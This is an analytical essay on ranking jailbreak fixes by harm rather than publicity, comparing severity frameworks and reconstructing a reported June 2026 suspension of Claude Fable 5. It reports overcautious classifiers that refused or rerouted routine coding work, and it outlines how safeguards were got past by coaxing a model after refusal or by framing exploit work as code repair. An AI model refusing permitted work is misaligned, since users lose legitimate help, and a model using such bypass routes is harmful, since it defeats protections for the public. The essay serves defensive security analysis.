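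The best reply is to count only the attention a jailbreak had received before the company acted. This works only if there is enough attention by then to be useful, and the GitHub data suggest that there often is. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws for which it has good evidence of exploitation by attackers. Akhoundali and colleagues compared each flaw's busiest 30 days on GitHub before CISA listed it with its busiest 30 days afterwards. Across 412 flaws, the average fell from 176 interactions before listing to 14 after, and official recognition can't have caused the earlier interest.

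This answers only part of the objection. To have something to compare, Akhoundali and colleagues included only flaws that had attracted some interest in the 30 days before listing. That excludes flaws that people ignored until they were listed, where a circular effect would be clearest. A government listing also isn't a repair, and the software company may have announced the flaw or released a patch earlier, which may have produced the interest. The comparison shows that attention can come before one kind of official action, but not that it is independent of what the developer does.

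Fixes can also distort the evidence in the opposite direction. A developer that fixes a dangerous jailbreak quickly will see little misuse of it afterwards, so the jailbreak may look unimportant in hindsight. To judge its earlier decisions fairly, the developer needs a record of what it knew and expected at the time.

### Useful evidence, best proxy or sole guide

Defenders may mean three different things when they say that developers should follow circulation. The weakest claim is that circulation is evidence of misuse and should affect a developer's estimate of it. A stronger claim is that circulation is a better proxy for misuse than any other single measure a developer could use. The strongest is that circulation alone should set the order of repairs.

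Software data support the weakest claim well. Akhoundali and colleagues found 2,012 flaws that scored at least 12 on their popularity measure. Of these, 873 (43%) appeared on lists of flaws that attackers had exploited, compared with only about 1.4% of all the flaws in their data. The lists are incomplete and may favour famous flaws, because people look harder for attacks on those flaws, but that is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

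Counting the people who discuss a flaw seems to predict misuse less well than counting those who take an interest in the tool for exploiting it. Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, collected a year of tweets that mentioned software flaws by catalogue number. Of 5,865 newly disclosed flaws, about 590 appeared in 50 tweets or more. Attackers had exploited roughly 40 of those, or 7%, compared with 1.3% of the whole set. Famous flaws such as Heartbleed drew comments from many users who had nothing useful to add. The two studies used different thresholds and different records of exploitation, so the 7% and the 43% aren't strictly comparable. But the contrast suggests that developers should care more about how many people have taken a working prompt than about how many have discussed it.

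The same data are strong evidence against using popularity alone. Of the 4,610 flaws that Akhoundali and colleagues listed as exploited, 3,737 scored below 12, and most of those had no GitHub project devoted to them. Nearly half of the exploited flaws in the Twitter study had fewer than 50 tweets. An organisation that patched only the popular flaws would do far better than one that chose at random, but would leave most of the exploited ones unpatched.

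The five claims include no comparison between circulation and the alternatives, such as a direct test of what a jailbreak can do, so they don't establish that circulation is the best single proxy. Akhoundali and colleagues concluded that no single source was enough for software. Their popularity measure has since become one of many inputs to version 5 of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw.

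None of the five claims is about how much harm each successful use of a jailbreak does. Circulation alone would be a sound basis for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first only if that harm were roughly the same for every jailbreak, or if the most harmful jailbreaks also spread the furthest.

Relying on circulation alone would also encourage people to manipulate it. Akhoundali and colleagues warn that attackers could use fake bookmarks to make trivial flaws look popular and waste defenders' time. Sabottke and colleagues considered several such attackers, from one who posts the ID numbers of random flaws to one with enough money to buy convincing accounts. A criminal group that knew a developer always fixed the most popular jailbreak first could promote a harmless one whenever it wanted to distract the engineers. If the developer treated popularity only as a reason to take a closer look, the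 same trick would waste only a few hours of testing.

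## Severity scores that count publicity as one factor

A developer can count publicity as one factor in a severity score by rating each jailbreak mainly on how much harm an attacker could do with it, then raising the rating if attackers can easily get the technique. This should appeal to critics of visibility bias, because it limits how much an embarrassing screenshot can raise a jailbreak's priority, and to those who think wide circulation justifies a faster fix, because a dangerous prompt that anyone can copy gets a higher rating. The two sides would still have to agree on how much weight to give publicity and how to rate a dangerous jailbreak that seems to be secret.

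### Three invented jailbreaks

Suppose a developer knows of three jailbreaks and counts the damage from a typical malicious use of jailbreak B as one unit of harm.

- Jailbreak A is viral. People use it 100,000 times a week, mostly for fun, and each use does an average of 0.001 units of harm.
- Jailbreak B is public but few people talk about it. Attackers use it 2,000 times a week and do 1 unit of harm each time.
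- Jailbreak C is universal, and a researcher has reported it privately. There is a 5% chance that an attacker has it too, and an attacker who had it would do 50,000 units of harm a week.

| Jailbreak | Calculation | Expected harm per week | Rank by attention | Rank by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 × 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.05 × 50,000 | 2,500 | 3 | 1 |

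If all three fixes take the same amount of work, a developer that follows public attention will make them in exactly the wrong order. People use A 50 times as often as B, but A does a twentieth of the harm.

C's first place depends on an uncertain estimate, though. The figure of 2,500 averages a 95% chance of no harm and a 5% chance of 50,000 units. If the chance that an attacker has C were 4%, B and C would tie. Below 4%, B should come first, and below 0.2%, even A would come ahead of C. Few developers could say with confidence whether the chance is 3% or 5%, so the order of B and C is close to a guess. A developer that worries more about disasters than about average harm might still reasonably fix C first.

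The developer can be much surer about A, which would overtake B only if each use did more than twenty times the estimated harm. The example therefore strongly supports the critics' case for moving the viral jailbreak down the queue, but gives much weaker support for putting the secret one at the top.

### How Anthropic's scale works

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The month before, the US government's order against Fable 5 had led to a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was, and Anthropic wanted a common way for companies and governments to describe such risks. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine is wary of one company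 drafting rules for the whole industry. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it will use the scale to grade failures of its own product.

Assessors rate a jailbreak in six steps:

1. They score its capability gain by comparing what the jailbroken model produces with what attackers can already get from public tools. The top score, 4, goes to expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, if misusing it would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level.
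2. They score its breadth, meaning how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single software flaw scores 0.
3. They score its ease of weaponization, which is how little effort and skill someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. This covers skill at using language models. Skill at hacking comes under capability gain.
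4. They score its discoverability.
5. They add the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.
6. They decide whether to raise the level. They may do so if the total seems to understate the danger, but they may never lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's level. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as details of a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no way to fix the jailbreak soon. Or the jailbreak may be much more dangerous when combined with others that remain open.

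The rule against lowering a level makes it harder for a company to understate its own failures, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider a real temptation. But a company that wanted a lower level could still set the four scores too low before adding them up. Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a level is also open-ended, so assessors under pressure over a famous jailbreak could raise its level and justify the increase as a judgement call.

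### What earns points for publicity

A technique gets the full discoverability score if it is already public or "so easy to find that it might as well be public". It gets 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find, is "kept confidential by a trusted reporter", or both. The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand describes a middle step for techniques that a standard red-teaming effort would find.

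These points depend on access to the technique, not on public attention. A working prompt on an obscure forum gets the same points as one that five million people have seen, and a famous screenshot with the prompt cropped out gets none. Publicity can therefore raise a jailbreak's score only once, when the technique becomes available. Jailbreak A would probably not receive these points at all, because a technique that does a thousandth of a unit of harm is likely to score zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring.

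El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, interprets discoverability more broadly, as a matter of who reported the technique, how they found it and how well known it is. Scoring jailbreaks by how well known they are could let public attention influence the scores again. Two assessors could also give different scores to a public prompt that hardly anyone has noticed.

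Publicity can lower a severity level as well as raise it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It compares two hypothetical jailbreaks that get a model to find the flaw, one that month, when no other tool could, and one today, when every security scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but today's jailbreak scores zero for capability gain and falls to CJS-0. Publishing a jailbreak makes the technique easier to obtain, while publishing what it produces leaves attackers with less to gain from it, so a post that does both could move the score either way.

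### Why adding can stand in for multiplying

Expected harm comes from multiplying the chance that an attacker has a jailbreak by the damage the attacker would do with it. Assessors using Anthropic's scale add scores instead. This can still give the right order if each score works like a logarithm, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log(p \times H) = \log p + \log H$$

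Here *p* is the chance that an attacker has the jailbreak and *H* is the weekly harm if one does. In base-10 logarithms, jailbreak C scores log 50,000 + log 0.05, which is about 4.7 − 1.3 = 3.4. Jailbreak B, which attackers certainly have, scores log 2,000, or about 3.3. C ranks just ahead, as it did before. Its secrecy lowers its score by 1.3 points, which is the same as dividing its harm by 20.

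Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", so adding points is reasonable. But the totals are reliable only if a point on one axis multiplies the danger by about as much as a point on another, and Anthropic gives no evidence that it does. C will rank too low if the gap between a public technique and a confidential one is worth a factor of 100 on the scale, and too high if it is worth a factor of 2.

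Logarithms also explain why Anthropic needs a separate rule for zero capability gain. Zero has no logarithm, so no number of points can represent a jailbreak that does no harm. Without the rule, a useless technique would still score points for being broad, easy to use and public. A discoverability score of 0, by contrast, puts a jailbreak on the lowest step for access without implying that no attacker could have it, and scoring continues.

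The rule applies only at exactly zero, however. A jailbreak that gives attackers slight help can still collect every point available for publicity.

### A ceiling on what publicity can add

The Frontier Model Forum addressed this problem in version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026. Kumari lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework also covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, and its four components resemble Anthropic's axes: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Assessors score each component from 0 to 3 and combine severity with likelihood (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Capability gain also sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating.

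Suppose assessors simply added four scores of 0 to 3, for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A famous prompt that helps attackers only slightly might score 1 for gain and 3 for everything else, a total of 10. A secret technique that helps them enormously with many tasks, but takes some skill to use, might score 3 for gain, 3 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 7. The famous prompt would rank first, but the order would be reversed if a gain of 1 limited a jailbreak to a low rating and a gain of 3 guaranteed it a high one. These scores and limits are invented, but any limits of this kind restrict how much publicity can raise the rating of a nearly harmless jailbreak or secrecy can lower that of a dangerous one.

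People who favour prioritising widely circulated jailbreaks could object that small harms add up. If each use of jailbreak A did 0.05 units of harm instead of 0.001, it would do 5,000 units a week, twice as much as C. A jailbreak that slightly improves scam messages might fit this pattern, because each message does little harm but criminals can send millions. A strict ceiling would keep such a jailbreak near the bottom of the ranking however much people misused it. Developers could avoid this by separately counting actual malicious uses and acting when the total is large.

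A ceiling also makes mistakes about capability gain more serious. If assessors wrongly believe that other models can already do what a jailbreak unlocks, high scores for scope and ease of use can't make up for the mistake.

Nobody should depend on these ratings yet, and the Forum itself has said so, Ferreira reports. It invited comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. Two tests would be especially useful. Separate teams could rate the same jailbreaks independently to see whether they agree. Developers could also compare old ratings with the misuse they later found, as researchers have done for software flaws.

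### Scores for governments and for catalogues

The CNAS proposal is meant to help US officials decide how strongly to respond to a jailbreak. It has four axes. Universality is whether the technique works on one prompt, on many prompts in one field or across several fields. Depth is whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks covers how dangerous the resulting content is and whether attackers could get it elsewhere. Diffusion is CNAS's term for discoverability.

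Diffusion covers publicity in more detail than Anthropic's discoverability because it separates publishing a technique from publishing a prompt. Someone who reads about a general method still has to build a working prompt, while someone who finds the prompt only has to copy it. Anthropic covers that difference under ease of weaponization. Like Anthropic, CNAS assesses how many people could use a jailbreak, not how many are talking about it.

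CNAS gives no numbers and no rule for combining the axes, so officials would have to decide whether a dangerous secret jailbreak outranks a milder public one. This avoids false precision but leaves officials more room to be swayed by headlines. CNAS proposes that government staff reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before judging its severity, which would give them at least some evidence besides press coverage.

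Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak does more damage when the model can act. According to Kumari, Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. Depth can also change quickly. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. Assessors who rated the early version would have had to re-rate it the same week.

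The jailbreak-testing company 0DIN leaves publicity out altogether. In 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, the company presents its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) as an equivalent of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security staff use to rate the severity of software flaws. JEF gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)$$

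- *V* is the share of AI companies tested whose models the technique works on.
- *M* is the share of individual models it works on.
- *R* is the share of prohibited subjects it can be adapted to.
- *F* is the fidelity of the answers, or how fully they supply the prohibited content.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a technique that works on models from three of five companies, on seven of ten models overall and for two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95. The score would not change if someone posted the technique online and thousands of criminals copied it.

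JEF is therefore free of visibility bias, but it doesn't prioritize harm either. Its formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that made every model recite instructions from a library book could score a perfect 10. The formula also doesn't give more weight to more dangerous subjects, although the tests listed in *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) cover chemical and biological threats as well as illegal drugs and copyright violations. Thal says the scores standardize how people triage and disclose jailbreaks, but a developer would need to add its own estimate of harm before using them to decide what to fix first. The scores are most useful for showing how many companies a single technique affects, which a developer can't learn by testing only its own models.

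### The problem with rating a confidential report as hard to obtain

Anthropic's "and/or" wording for the lowest discoverability score could support two conflicting scores for the same jailbreak. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in one afternoon and tells only the developer. It could score high because it is easy to find, or 0 because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. IT Brief New Zealand paraphrases the lowest step as requiring specialist work "and" confidential reporting, which would rule out a 0 in this case. That rule is more sensible, and Anthropic could adopt it by changing "and/or" to "and".

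Even with that change, a more basic problem would remain. By staying silent, the researcher avoids spreading the technique, but others can still find it independently, and the developer can't tell from that silence whether somebody already has. One person's discovery of the jailbreak is also some evidence that others can find it.

Suppose 20 researchers each spend a month attacking a model and one of them finds jailbreak C. Each had roughly a 1 in 20 chance, so one equally skilled attacker who spent a month looking would have about a 5% chance of finding it too, the figure used in the example. But if 40 such attackers were looking independently, the chance that at least one had found it would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. C's expected harm would rise to more than 43,000 units a week, over twenty times that of B, even though the researcher had leaked nothing. A single discovery is a weak basis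 for estimating anyone's chances, and real attackers may be fewer or less skilled. Still, the number of capable people looking matters at least as much as whether the person who reported the jailbreak keeps it secret.

How much protection comes from keeping a jailbreak confidential also depends on how well the model is defended. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under 300 dollars, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Confidentiality would do little to protect either of the weaker models, because an attacker could afford to repeat the search. It is more plausible that attackers would need months of specialist work to break the other two, though an expert team can sometimes succeed much faster, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it broke GPT-5.5 in six hours.

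These searches show that people can find some universal jailbreak, but not that they would find the one in the report. If attackers can easily find a substitute, keeping the reported jailbreak secret offers less protection than it seems to, but a narrow fix for it will also prevent less harm. The developer would then have more reason to work on a class-level fix and less reason to rush a fix for one prompt.

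Anthropic's scheme treats a level as a minimum, so assessors can raise it if they suspect that an attacker has the same technique. None of the three reasons Anthropic lists for raising a level is about independent discovery, but the list isn't exhaustive, and jailbreak C could qualify under a listed reason if it exploited something the developer couldn't fix quickly.

This is a fair reply to the charge that the scale forces developers to neglect secret jailbreaks, but a weaker one to the charge that it encourages them to. An assessor has to think of the possibility, argue for it without direct evidence, and justify a higher level to busy colleagues. If nobody does, C stays at 0. Anthropic could instead have assessors estimate the chance that somebody else has the technique, and give a 0 only when they can defend a low number. One test would be to ask a second team, which hasn't seen the report,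 to attack the same model for a week. If that team finds the technique, others could discover it too, and its discoverability is not zero.

The wording may also affect how researchers behave. If a developer orders its repairs by CJS level, researchers who act responsibly by reporting a jailbreak privately would get the slowest response, and they would know that publishing the prompt would raise its discoverability score. A developer could remove much of this incentive to publish by promising a deadline for confidential reports that doesn't depend on their discoverability.

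### Searching for users before choosing an order

The developer can also try to find out whether an attacker has C. Suppose each fix takes a week, so the jailbreak fixed second stays open for an extra week. In that week, B would cause 2,000 units of harm and C would cause an expected 2,500, so without further information, fixing C first is the better choice.

Now suppose that staff can search old logs for signs of C, and that a search would detect an attacker who has C half the time. There is a 2.5% chance that they find one, in which case they fix C first and the extra week of B causes 2,000 units of harm. If they find nothing, the chance that an attacker has C falls to about 2.6%. That is below the 4% threshold, so they fix B first, and the expected harm from C is about 1,280 units. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected harm is 1,300 units, compared with 2,000 without the search.

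Even a search that misses half of all attackers is therefore worth 700 units if it is quick, but delaying both repairs for a day would cancel about 640 of those units. The calculation also depends on staff knowing roughly how much their search would miss. If they treated an empty search as proof that nobody had C, they would ignore the remaining 1 in 39 chance that an attacker had it.

### From a severity level to a place in the queue

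The order in which to fix jailbreaks depends on how dangerous each one is, how much work the fix takes, and how much harm it would prevent. A severity level describes only the danger. Anthropic allows assessors to raise the level of a jailbreak that will take a long time to patch, which makes sense when the level is used to tell a government how worried to be. But a team deciding what to fix first might have to split its engineers between a Critical jailbreak that needs six months of work and several High ones that each need a day.

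Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems from software security. Two of them treat severity and likelihood separately, with CVSS rating the severity of a flaw and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimating the likelihood of an attack. The third, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, uses a series of questions to help staff decide how soon to act. A jailbreak team could likewise record the harm, the chance of misuse and the work required as separate entries, so that a change in one wouldn't be hidden in a total. When somebody leaked jailbreak C, for example, staff would update the chance that attackers had it but not the harm.

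Separate entries would also help when several jailbreaks share a level, which is bound to happen with only five levels. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so two jailbreaks rated High could differ severalfold in the harm they do. Without another way to choose between them, the team will probably fix the one in the news first.

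## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models over a jailbreak. Anthropic had no agreed scale of jailbreak severity to cite. Two separate jailbreak claims about one of the models, Claude Fable 5, were circulating that week. One had spread widely on social media, and the other was in a private report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Each has been blamed for the suspension. The lesson about public attention depends on which claim officials were reacting to.

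### The release and the viral claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers pass risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers from the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the release, and none found a universal jailbreak.

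Shortly after the release, the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said on X that they had got past the safeguards and obtained useful information about cyberattacks, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted several screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions for how it should behave.

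Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. The model itself can decline a request, or a separate classifier can block it. Anthropic said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that this had not disabled the classifiers. It added that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

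Outsiders can check part of this by comparing the screenshots with public sources, but only Anthropic's records show which model wrote an answer. A mix-up between models is plausible because Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8. The review of recent use is weaker evidence, because a jailbreak that evades the monitors may also evade a later search. Getting a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse is a jailbreak by the usual definition, so the real disagreement was about severity.

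### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon's researchers had meanwhile tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known security flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

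Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

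Other accounts differ on the details. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the test may not have been Amazon's idea. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

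At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat, according to an Anthropic source. Hours of calls failed to settle the matter. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

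The order was apparently intended to make the model unavailable. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Amodei said the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick replied that this was the point.

Officials were already considering export controls before anyone reported a jailbreak. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The order is therefore a poor measure of how serious officials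 thought the jailbreak was, and they might have responded to a jailbreak of another company's model with only a phone call.

### Which jailbreak led to the order

Hall, writing for the jailbreak-testing company 0DIN four days after the order, called Pliny's viral jailbreak the order's proximate cause. He offers no evidence beyond the timing. Anthropic attributes the order to the Amazon report, as do Fortune and Axios, whose reconstructions draw on sources from both sides of the dispute. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, claims from Amazon and another researcher had both reportedly alarmed the administration. If the other researcher was Pliny, the viral post may have made officials more willing to believe Amazon, but there is much stronger evidence that Amazon's report prompted the order.

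The case is therefore mainly about official attention. Hardly anyone outside the companies and the government had seen Amazon's report when Lutnick signed the order, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The technique became urgent because one chief executive mentioned it to the right officials, though such a mention is no better a guide to harm than five million views. It became famous because the government then acted on it.

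Pliny's claim drew the public's attention, and Anthropic rebutted it, but the fix it announced at the end of June was for Amazon's technique. This is evidence against the view that developers simply fix whatever goes viral, although Anthropic may have made other changes without announcing them.

### How much harm the technique could do

Anthropic mainly argued that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model meant for simple tasks. Anthropic called the technique a borderline case because it gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a safety margin.

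The exploit fits this description less well than the repairs do. When Anthropic later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should block, it classed developing exploits as high-risk and fixing simple flaws as benign. This exploit probably did no harm, since Haiku 4.5 could write the same one, but it was still something the safeguards should have stopped.

Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, didn't think the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. People who defend software routinely find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and she considers this the most valuable thing a model can help them do. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that attackers could benefit too, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. An attacker could compare the code before and after the repair to learn where the flaw was, but would still have to work out how to exploit it.

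About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that they already used other models for the same work. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is evidence about what comparable models can do rather than an independent assessment of the jailbreak.

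The government saw the jailbreak as a way to gain access to Mythos 5's abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* relays a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser, who said that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that a way to operate a cyberweapon was bound to be serious. Sources close to Anthropic deny that the company refused to fix anything.

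Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denies this, and nothing in Moussouris's description of Amazon's report supports it. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If confirmed, that would have been real evidence of misuse, but Nolan writes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and thezvi cites reporting by The Verge that officials had confused it with the earlier dispute over foreign access to Mythos.

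A better argument for the government is that a technique that works on easy tasks may also work on harder ones. Amazon's researchers used tasks that weaker models could also do, so their results don't show whether the technique would have failed on more difficult tasks. Thezvi, who thinks the order was a blunder, illustrates this with a bear that has only eaten a couple of flowers but is still out of its cage. This argument would also explain why officials left GPT-5.5 alone. They told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

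Thezvi proposes an experiment that would settle the question:

1. Take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos 5 could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Ask people who don't know where the flaw is, or what kind it is, to attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique.
3. Ask others to try with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compare the results.

If the people using Fable 5 did clearly better, that would suggest the technique had unlocked some of the abilities that worried the government. Thezvi expects they wouldn't. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It is good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated was nearly harmless, but much weaker evidence that the technique could not have done more.

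### The new classifier and its price

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Johnson puts the figure at 99.9%, which is more than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

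When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, among other models, could find the same flaws. If that is true, the fix prevents almost none of the harm that Amazon demonstrated, no matter how reliably it blocks the technique. The fix is useful mainly if the government was right to worry that the technique could have gone further.

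The fix caused more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't publish a figure. Even a small increase could affect many people. For example, if programmers sent Fable 5 ten million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, another 10,000 requests a day would go to the weaker model.

In July, it-daily's *False Positives* described developers' complaints about how Fable 5 handled routine tasks. In one case, it would not scan source code for unused lines without switching to Opus first. Words such as "security" or "unsafe" in a project's files could also cause a switch or a refusal, and developers using C, C++ or Rust seemed to be affected most. The new classifier may not have caused all of this, because security staff were already joking about Fable 5's caution on the day it came out.

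Anthropic has since reported progress in reducing false alarms in another field. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says an update cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. A developer that rushes out an overcautious fix may therefore be able to eliminate many of the resulting false alarms later, if it keeps working on the problem after the pressure has gone.

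Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether a classifier could block the technique, but the extra false alarms support her warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and the company had good reason to repeat the most flattering part. If the summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the original safeguards, which other officials had treated as broken.

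A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, after two weeks without it. They had lost it because of a jailbreak of Fable 5, although Mythos 5 users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards restricted. For a company using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in its own systems, the suspension may have done more damage than the jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

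### 0DIN's count of working jailbreaks

Other techniques besides Amazon's also worked on Fable 5. Mozilla's 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 (30% fewer) and 11 on Fable 5 (88% fewer than on Opus 4.8).

Hall credited Anthropic with making each model harder to jailbreak than the last. The trend is encouraging, but the latest drop may be smaller than it looks. The suspension cut short 0DIN's testing of Fable 5, so Hall treated 11 as a minimum and expected the number to rise when the model returned. The catalogue also consists of jailbreaks that people had already found, which a developer can prepare for. A lower count is useful evidence that old techniques have stopped working, but it doesn't measure how well the model would resist a new one.

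The counts don't measure severity. If the 130 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 produced mostly rude jokes, and the 11 that worked on Fable 5 produced ransomware, Fable 5 would be the more dangerous model despite having fewer working jailbreaks. 0DIN has its own formula for scoring jailbreaks, but Hall doesn't report scores for any of the 11. His post also advertises 0DIN's scanner.

### What critics and defenders can take from the case

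Critics can point to a jailbreak with little demonstrated capability gain that got top priority because powerful people had noticed it. Anthropic's behavior on the phone seems to have mattered as much as the technique. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. A company's tone doesn't change what an attacker can do with a jailbreak, though officials may reasonably care whether the company takes warnings seriously.

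The case is much weaker evidence that attention delays more important repairs. Anthropic must have put skilled staff on the new classifier, but nobody has shown what they would have worked on otherwise. The company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards before the launch by moving staff from other teams, so the extra work may have taken time from other products rather than from more urgent jailbreaks. The case also provides no evidence about attacks that capable actors keep secret.

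Defenders of outside pressure can point to how much Anthropic did within three weeks of the order. By 30 June it had trained the classifier, published draft criteria for rating a jailbreak's severity, and opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws. It was also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The HackerOne programme covered only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, though.

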